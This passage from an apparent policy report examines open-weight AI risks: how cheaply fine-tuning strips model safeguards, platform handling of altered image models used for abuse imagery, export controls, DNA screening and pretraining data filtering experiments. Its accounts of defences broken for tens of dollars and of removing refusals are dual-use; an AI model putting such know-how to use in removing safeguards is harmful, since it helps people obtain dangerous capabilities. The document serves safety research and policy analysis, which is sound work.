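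The size of this gap is uncertain because the defenders' claims are measured in training examples and the outside results in training steps. One step usually uses several examples, so a defence that withstands 5,000 examples in batches of ten has withstood only 500 steps. Hossain and colleagues describe the same comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. The difference in units does not fully explain the disagreement between defenders and outside testers, because outside teams have repeatedly broken methods designed specifically to resist tampering.

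One reason for the disagreement is that researchers choose which attacks to test their own defences against. A defence may stop the attack its designers had in mind but fail when somebody changes the settings. Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models and then tried up to 40 variations of each attack. On the two models that already had safety or instruction training, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from at least 0.38 to below 0.10, yet harmfulness after tampering still averaged 0.70 or more. The seventh lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference to the other two.

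The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% of the training data harmful. After careful tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Current methods may therefore help a well-meaning company whose training data contains a little harmful material, but they offer little protection against someone trying to remove the safeguards. The study tested defences that aim to preserve refusals, so it is not direct evidence about unlearning.

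### Why training steps are a poor measure

A safeguard that withstands ten times as many training steps can still be inexpensive to remove, because a step on a small model can take a fraction of a second. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a new defence raised the price of an attack from $5 to $50, it would deter some curious users but hardly anyone planning a serious crime.

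Step counts also leave out what may be the hardest parts of an attack: obtaining suitable training data, knowing how to run the training, and trying again when the first attempt fails or ruins the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting the data is a serious obstacle. If it is, some safeguards may be stronger than their step counts suggest. Developers would learn more from an estimate of the total money, time and skill needed to produce a capable model without safeguards, including failed attempts, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.

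A safeguard can be worth having even if it can eventually be broken. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning data can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make the work sufficiently burdensome. A safeguard would be strong enough if breaking it cost more than getting the same help elsewhere, such as from another model or a human expert. The safeguards tested so far can be broken for tens of dollars, which is far below that level.

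### Casual users, large models and shared copies

The experiments all assume a user who wants to remove the safeguards, but most people who download a model do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove them. Casper and colleagues consider it very valuable to release filters with a model, even though users can easily disable them. A filter that is on by default protects a school or small business that would not have thought to add one, and it may stop someone who acts on impulse and gives up after a refusal.

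The largest models are also harder to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their standard software to remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-weight Llama model, even with eight of the most powerful graphics cards then in common use. They had to write a separate program for a compressed version, and one of their methods still would not run on it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has roughly seven times as many weights. Very large models can still be tampered with, though. By July 2026 researchers had experimented with removing refusals from Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion weights. Such attempts are less predictable at that scale and often damage the model.

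Both points matter less once somebody shares an altered copy. Tse and colleagues observe that a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. The person who makes the copy needs skill, money and perhaps many attempts, but everyone else only has to download it. Protection against casual misuse then depends mostly on how hard the altered copy is to find.

Hardware remains an obstacle for very large models, because an altered copy of a three-trillion-weight model is just as hard to run as the original. But OpenAI says its small model gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. It is somewhat reassuring that the safety-gap results suggest removing refusals increases a small model's dangerous capabilities less than a large one's.

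Someone with enough servers could also run an altered version of a very large model and sell access to it online. Customers would need no technical skill or expensive hardware. But such a service has an operator, a web address and probably a payment system, so the authorities would have someone to pursue.

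## What can hosting platforms and governments still control after release?

A developer can do little about private copies of its model, but other organisations still control things that many users need. Hosting platforms can delete files, cloud companies can turn customers away, and governments can restrict exports, prosecute users and regulate the sale of dangerous goods. How much these controls achieve depends on the crime. Image generators altered to produce child sexual abuse material are a difficult case because they run on ordinary home computers and the image itself is the harm, so an offender needs nothing else.

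### How common the altered image models are

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to view suspected abuse material and have it taken down. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that in 2025 IWF analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before, and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

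The jump in videos probably reflects real growth, but it doesn't reliably measure the rate of growth. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* warns that its findings do not measure global prevalence. The count also covers every kind of AI tool, so it can't show what share came from altered open models.

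In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 altered models on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likeness of identified victims. Many altered models are small add-on files that change the output of a larger public model. The IWF reports that these files often remain available after attempts to remove them, because people can share them privately and use them offline.

| Who acts | What they can see | What they can stop | How a determined user avoids it |
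|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files and their descriptions | Downloads from its own site | Gets a copy elsewhere |
| Cloud or inference provider | The customer's account and often the requests | Use of its servers | Runs the model at home |
| Export authority | Licence applications and large contracts | Foreign access to chips, hosted models and unpublished weights | Downloads public weights |
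| Police and prosecutors | Shared images, reports and seized devices | People they can identify | Stays anonymous or shares nothing |
| DNA supplier | The order and the customer | Delivery of dangerous sequences | Looks for a supplier that does not check |

### How platforms decide what to remove

Models are harder for a hosting platform to judge than videos, which it can usually judge by watching them. Gorwa and Veale explain in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024) that this is because models are both content and tools. A model may reproduce illegal material from its training data, like any other illegal upload, but people can also use it for purposes that nobody could guess from the file. Gorwa and Veale studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, which specialises in image generators, deal with this.

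In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open text model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He used it to post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it with a click. Staff later decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" that others might need for research on detecting hate speech.

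Gorwa and Veale describe four practices that platforms have developed: encouraging restrictive licences, limiting who can download certain models, scanning uploads automatically, and writing policies in public discussion with users. They consider all four important but limited. When they wrote, platforms were largely setting their own rules, because neither the main laws on online platforms nor those on AI clearly covered them.

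Platforms' removal decisions can be inconsistent. Hugging Face removed two models that imitated Xi Jinping singing (both discussed by Gorwa and Veale) but left up a similar model of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

A model built to produce abuse images has no legitimate use, so it can't be defended as only a tool, and a platform that finds one can easily decide to remove it. The decision is much harder for the general-purpose image model underneath, because artists and designers use it too. Removing every add-on file from a site therefore leaves the base model available, and anyone with the skill can alter it again.

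### What platforms removed and what stayed available

Pressure from payment processors led Civitai to announce a ban in May 2025 on models that recreate real people, which its users had used to make sexual images without consent. Users organised an archive and uploaded the banned models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them that July.

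Reporters at the news site Transformer found models on Hugging Face for making sexual images of celebrities, including teenagers, and sent the company the models' URLs. Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company knew where the remaining models were, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they stayed up.

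A year later, the European non-profit AI Forensics investigated Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets people use models on the company's site without downloading them. Its researchers asked popular image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven of the top nine complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). They also set up their own Spaces, and AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that 73% of the requests they monitored were sexual and that 6.7% targeted a minor.

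Most of this evidence concerns sexual images of real people of any age, so it shows how platforms behave but doesn't measure how many child abuse models they have removed. The failures also have different causes. Hugging Face can't stop someone from using a downloaded file, but it provides the servers that run Spaces. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, says that a hosting site that also runs models may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. The Spaces results are therefore evidence of weak enforcement where Hugging Face could still control use.

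The Civitai ban removed the files from a site where people could both find a model and generate images with it, though the files reappeared elsewhere. A ban has very little effect on people who already belong to a forum that trades such models.

### Cloud companies and inference providers

An inference provider runs models on its servers for paying customers. In late 2023, Civitai's image-generation service relied on one called OctoML, which generated images from users' prompts on servers rented from Amazon. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML introduced new safeguards, then stopped working with Civitai days after 404 Media's investigation, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

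A provider can discover misuse of an open model and stop it for a whole site at once. But OctoML acted decisively only after journalists published what it had been doing, which suggests that providers need some outside pressure. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that policymakers should recognise that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

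The case for controlling use through server providers is more convincing for the largest language models than for image generators. Most people can run such large models only on rented servers, where a company has their account and payment records, but they can run an altered image model without a provider.

Providers that do see requests often lack agreed ways to report what they find. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed the problem for the US standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which track whether a system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how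 it affects society more widely.

Developers, hosts and providers each see only part of what happens. A developer learns how its model is used only if the company running it monitors that use and shares what it finds. The company's activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Rao and colleagues also found no agreed standard for reporting incidents, and participants were unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

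Better standards would help two cloud companies recognise the same abusive customer, but they would do little about private copies of a model. The NIST report doesn't cover the spread of models. Its account of monitoring assumes that somebody operates a system and can measure it, which is true of a hosted image generator but not of a model file on an offender's laptop.

### Tracing images and copies

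Investigators who find an abuse image may want to know whether AI made it and which model was used. A watermark can help with both. It is a usually invisible pattern that software adds to an image and a matching detector can recognise. The Partnership on AI workshop considered watermarks promising for images, audio and video, but found no robust method for text from either open or closed models. Someone running a model privately can leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark doesn't rule out AI or any particular model.

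Image files sometimes also contain written records of the model, software and add-on files that produced them. The altered models may contain captions or file names from the images used to train them, which could help police identify victims. The IWF warns that offenders can often remove these records entirely. The records are most useful against people who are careless or don't know they exist.

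Tests of model ancestry check whether one model was derived from another. A developer can train a "fingerprint" into a model, an unusual response to a secret input, and later check whether a service suspected of using that model gives the same response. The developer doesn't need access to the service's weights, but further training may weaken the fingerprint.

Another test compares the weights directly. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning normally changes the weights only slightly, so an altered copy remains recognisably similar to its parent. Heavy retraining or merging with other models makes the similarity harder to detect. If somebody trains a new model on an old one's answers (distillation), the two may share no weights, so the test can miss the connection.

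Add-on files contain only the changes to a base model, so they need a different approach. An investigator can look for the base model that the file fits. Casper and colleagues list tools for tracing models as an open technical problem, partly because open models are often modified many times in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a harm.

Even when ancestry tests work perfectly, they can't identify who altered a model. They can show that an abuse model descends from a particular public model, but thousands or millions of people may have downloaded that model. The tests are probably most useful to hosting platforms, which can use them to catch slightly changed versions of models that staff have already removed.

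Exact copies are much easier to catch. A platform can calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and block any upload with the same code. Organisations already use hashes to find known abuse images. If Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it banned in 2025, Hugging Face could have recognised any that users re-uploaded unchanged. Changing a file changes its hash, but users would have had to alter each of the 5,000 models to avoid the check.

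### Where export controls can work

Export controls require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, Lawfare, September 2026) argues that these controls can still reduce the risks from open models after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, which are steps that many users have to go through and a few companies control. Recent American policy gives some idea of where such steps exist.

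Export controls are poorly suited to published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but excluded weights that anyone could download. Including them would have required developers to check every recipient. Just Security, an online law and security journal, objects that such checks would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, finds that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

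Hosted models are easier to control than open-weight ones, though a US attempt in 2026 was clumsy. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

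The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is legally unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to its model and receives a reply. Still, one letter was enough to make two hosted models unavailable worldwide. If the developer of an open model had received the same letter, every downloaded copy would still have worked.

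Computing power looks like the strongest chokepoint, because advanced chips are physical goods and the largest models need many of them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that offer remote access to computing power (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Such rules may make it harder for foreign organisations to train or run the largest models at scale, but they do not affect image generators that run on a home graphics card.

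Governments can also restrict what their own developers release. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that China was considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. Because Chinese companies make the most capable open models, these restrictions could affect the supply of new ones more than any US policy. However, they would apply before release and would not recall existing copies.

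### Criminal law

Criminal law applies regardless of a model's licence, and legislators can ban abuse images, the models altered to produce them, or both. A ban on the models lets police act when they find one on a seized computer, without first proving that the owner used it.

In February 2025 the UK government announced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse material. In March 2026 the bill containing the offence was in the House of Lords, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) expected it to become law within weeks. The EU was negotiating a directive that could ban such models, and IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* argues for the ban. A separate EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent also covers child abuse images. According to AI Forensics, that ban starts on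 2 December 2026.

In March 2026, no US federal law explicitly banned AI generators of child abuse images. Prosecutors could charge people who produced such images under child abuse laws if the image depicted a real child, and under obscenity laws if it was entirely artificial. But a federal district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of such images. Someone could therefore face prosecution in Britain for keeping a file that was not clearly illegal in the United States.

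These laws can deter people who fear being caught, and they give police a reason to investigate those who sell or share altered models. They work best when misuse leaves evidence that other people can find. Offenders who use the dark web are harder to identify, and someone who shares nothing may never attract attention.

### Barriers outside AI

Some crimes require more than a model's output. A person who gets dangerous biological advice from an altered language model still needs laboratory skill and physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check each requested sequence against known dangerous ones and verify that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

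Screening began as a voluntary practice. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how the United States moved towards requiring it through executive action and proposed legislation. Parts of the industry and both main parties support a legal requirement. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have parallel efforts. Hopkins suggests that if the United States made screening a condition of selling to its large market, foreign suppliers might adopt it without a treaty.

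In November 2026, the new US federal policy on DNA screening covered only government-funded science, and Congress would have to extend it to other buyers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system workable and says the text of such a law already exists. Until Congress extends the policy, a supplier outside it can decide how carefully to check its customers.

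Abuse imagery has no equivalent barrier because the offender doesn't need to order anything. The nearest substitute is to stop the images from spreading. Platforms can block known images by their hashes, but a newly generated image isn't on any hash list until an analyst finds it and adds its hash.

### Which harms and actors these controls reach

Some control is still possible after release when misuse depends on an identifiable company. A business that sells sexual images needs payment processors and usually servers, and Civitai changed its rules under pressure from such companies. An organisation that wants to run one of the largest open models needs chips or a cloud account. Somebody planning a biological attack may need a DNA supplier, whose screening could stop them even if they had removed every safeguard from their model.

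The claim is close to true for an individual who runs a small model at home and already has everything else the crime requires. Removing models from public sites may keep some people from reaching that position, so it is worth doing even when copies survive elsewhere. But once somebody has saved an altered image model, platforms, cloud companies and export authorities can no longer intervene. Police may find the file if the person shares images or comes under suspicion for another reason, but by then the person may have been making abuse images for years.

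## Does removing dangerous material from training data work?

Developers can use data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that a copy on a private machine has less to offer the person who controls it. Filtering should outlast refusal training, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public test of data filtering, cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves its underlying abilities intact, so a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back. If the model never read the material, an attacker has to teach it, which takes documents covering the missing facts and enough training for the model to absorb them.

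Filtering may still leave a model with dangerous knowledge, because language models can sometimes infer information that no single document contains. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered data. Like any safeguard in a model's weights, filtering can only make an attack harder, so its value depends on how much harder.

### How a filter works

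O'Brien and Casper's team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. To define the hazard, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Its makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology, which the team used as examples of what to remove and what to keep. A company filtering for real hazards would have to decide for itself which material belongs in each group, which O'Brien and colleagues say they did not attempt.

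The researchers next built a keyword filter. They used a language model to pick out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from 15,231 of the weapons-related papers. They dropped terms that were just as common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178. A program then searched every training document for these terms and set aside any document with two or more. The search took little compute and cleared 91.6% of the roughly 410 million web documents in the main training set.

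A classifier then estimated the probability that each document set aside by the search was hazardous. It was a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. The researchers removed every document that scored above about 1%, so they clearly preferred losing harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the web also contains lecture notes, exams and news articles. To prepare the classifier for these, the team used a language model to rewrite papers in those three forms. They also added labels for about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged.

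Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. Its share of processor time was much larger, probably because the filter used the hardware less efficiently. The filtering run occupied 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train a model. But a developer can filter a dataset once and then train many models on it.

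The researchers trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens came from a mix with more scientific writing. The filtered models read as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so any difference between them should come from what the text contained. Finally, the researchers tested every model on the hazardous subject and on unrelated ones.

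### Precision, recall and the second stage

A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones, and the second mistake is very common because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a developer has 500 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 500,000, are hazardous, and its filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter would remove 475,000 hazardous documents and about 25 million harmless ones, and leave 25,000 hazardous documents in the training data.

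Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 95%. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 475,000 out of about 25.5 million, or 1.9%. Precision is low because there are 999 harmless documents for every hazardous one, so a small error rate among the harmless documents produces about 25 million false alarms.

Now suppose the developer passes the flagged documents to a slower, more thorough classifier. It confirms 98% of the hazardous ones and removes the flag from 90% of the harmless ones.

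| Invented example | First filter alone | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 475,000 | 465,500 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 25,000 | 34,500 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 25 million | about 2.5 million |
| Recall | 95% | 93.1% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 15.7% |

The second stage returns about 22.5 million harmless documents to the training data, many of them probably ordinary biology and medicine, but it also lets through 9,500 more hazardous ones. The compute is manageable because the careful classifier runs on only about 5% of the collection. However, it can't catch the 25,000 hazardous documents that the first filter missed, so the first filter needs high recall even if its precision is very low.

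The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* fits this pattern. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in labelled tests, but only 58% or 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, depending on the test set. That percentage was almost certainly lower in real use, because over a third of the test documents were hazardous by the researchers' definition. The blocklist flagged 8.4% of the main training set, about 35 million documents. When the researchers added the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, they removed 0.94% of the training set.

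### What the filtered models knew

Some questions on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark, can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

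| Filter used | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, all three filtered models scored close to chance. With the options shown, the best of them still kept half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain some of that remaining lead. They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to such tests. Extra practice on harmless multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about two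 points, so the gap between them remained.

Filtering did little harm to unrelated abilities. The general tests covered academic subjects, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday situations. The blocklist alone lowered the score on academic subjects from 44.9% to 43.2%, and adding the classifier in the last phase brought it back to 44.8%. The higher averages in the last two rows come largely from the reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

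These models had modest capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. That version scored 43% on the repaired set, compared with 65% for a Llama model of similar size. Filtering would have more hazardous knowledge to remove from a stronger model, but a stronger model may also be better at reconstructing what was removed.

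### How much retraining the models withstood

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the weapons-related papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal processing. Some of those models also had latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model against it. In earlier tests, circuit breaking had been among the most tamper-resistant methods available.

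Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these methods. When the team fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no gain in knowledge of the hazardous topics. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but would be unlikely to undo filtering.

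Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The two approaches can also be combined, and it was harder to get correct answers from models with both by showing them a series of worked examples.

The figure of 10,000 steps needs careful interpretation because it was the full length of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resisting up to that point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimates that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing.

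Maiwald and colleagues point out that safeguards added after pretraining can be undone with almost no computing, so filtering raises the price of an attack, but only to tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much, and that anyone equipped to run 100 can probably run thousands. They place more hope in the difficulty of getting good training documents. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they cover fairly harmless material. That figure includes several subjects and the test questions, so it overstates the cost of a single training collection. A collection on real weapons might still need expertise that few people have. Nobody has measured how the quality of such a collection affects the result, so this barrier is plausible but unproven. It also has to stop everyone, since one person who restores the knowledge can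 share the altered model.

### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

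Filtering lowered the score on hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's lead over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is well outside the reported margin of error of 0.4 points for each score. But the unfiltered model scored poorly to begin with, so the drop is weak evidence of how filtering would work on a model that answers most such questions correctly. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, and rose or fell depending on how strict the filter was.

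Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers for finding dangerous documents, from matching a list of dangerous names to asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge each document. They tested most of these on documents that an AI model had written for the purpose. Claude did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the team tried it as a second stage after the small model.

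The two-stage filter did worse than the small model alone, and slightly increased the trained model's score on the hazard questions. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones used in the comparison. A second stage therefore helps only if it judges real documents well, and a developer may not find out whether it does until after training a model on the filtered data.

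The experiment is evidence that filtering reduces a model's hazardous knowledge with little loss of other abilities. It did not test whether fine-tuning could restore that knowledge, so it provides no evidence on tamper resistance, which matters most once the weights are public.

### Filtering out toxic text

Whereas the other two teams tried to remove technical knowledge, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to remove toxic and generally harmful text. They also rewrote some harmful passages, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why an idea is sensitive.

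O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the resulting models, each with 1.7 billion weights, and found that filtering made them only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. The filtered models were also easier to manipulate with a series of examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering is suited to removing precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. A model can be abusive or compliant without knowing any particular fact, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent either behavior.

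### Later experiments

Three studies from 2026 tested the same basic idea on other models and subjects. Their models were all smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance* but ranged widely in size, so together the studies can show how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing whole documents is crude because it also removes harmless text. For example, an early OpenAI model learned some basic French from English pages that contained an occasional French phrase. Filtering out every page with French on it would have removed a great deal of English.

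Both methods left general knowledge largely intact and worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. For the model trained without individual medical words, the equivalent was one seven-thousandth, and it scored close to chance on two medical exams. It could still learn to refuse medical questions despite knowing very little medicine. The model trained without medical documents learned this poorly and also refused many ordinary requests.

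Rathi and Radford also tested how much labelling mistakes matter. When they added errors to a good classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text, because larger models still learned other subjects from what was left. A developer with text to spare can therefore accept lower precision to get higher recall, although heavier filtering did lower performance in general.

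Their results on tamper resistance are less encouraging. Restoring medical ability to the largest model took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning after document filtering as after a standard unlearning method. Removing individual words instead of whole documents raised that to 13 times. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents and reported an advantage of more than ten times, but over a different set of methods.

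In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found something similar in models of up to a billion weights. After ordinary document filtering, their largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little training. O'Brien's team asked factual questions, which a model can answer only if it has learned the facts. The studies also used models of different sizes and filtered subjects of different breadth. No single number therefore describes how long the effect of filtering lasts, and a developer that quotes one should say what counted as recovery.

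Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make filtering last longer. At every fiftieth training step, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its performance on general text barely declined. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it seems to grow with size. But 2.1 million tokens is only about twenty novels, and nobody has published a test of the method on a model large enough to be dangerous.

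Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and help scientists predict how proteins behave. Developers usually release these models openly, and some already leave viruses out of the training data for safety. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, significantly so in the two largest sizes, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. As the models grew, the filtered versions improved on viral proteins only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones. Most of the measured loss came from one virus family, the retroviruses.

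Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost capability. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end processor, or about $80. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective, but that someone with modest computing power and the relevant data can undo it. That data may be easier to get than data on weapons expertise, since biologists share protein sequences in large public databases.

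These studies give good evidence that filtering removes more ability from larger models, at least up to a few billion weights. Their results differ on whether that ability is also harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the fine-tuning needed, as a share of the original training, fell with model size, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, the number of tokens needed after filtering alone fell slightly, from 130,000 in the smallest to 100,000 in the largest. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering could start to remove less ability as models grow, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

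### Why larger tests are missing

The largest open models have hundreds of times as many weights as any in these experiments, and a controlled test requires training at least two models from scratch. A $476,000 contract covered the computing for the training runs in *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies could afford such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims.

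Several companies say they filter their training data. OpenAI says in its model card for gpt-oss that it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed such statements in August 2025 and found none that gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Casper and colleagues, a group led by the same two researchers, report that the filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, and say that such gaps in model cards make it hard to tell why one filter succeeds and another fails.

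## Where does filtering training data fall short?

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss with filters it had made for GPT-4o, but this had little effect. Casper and colleagues think the results of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it.

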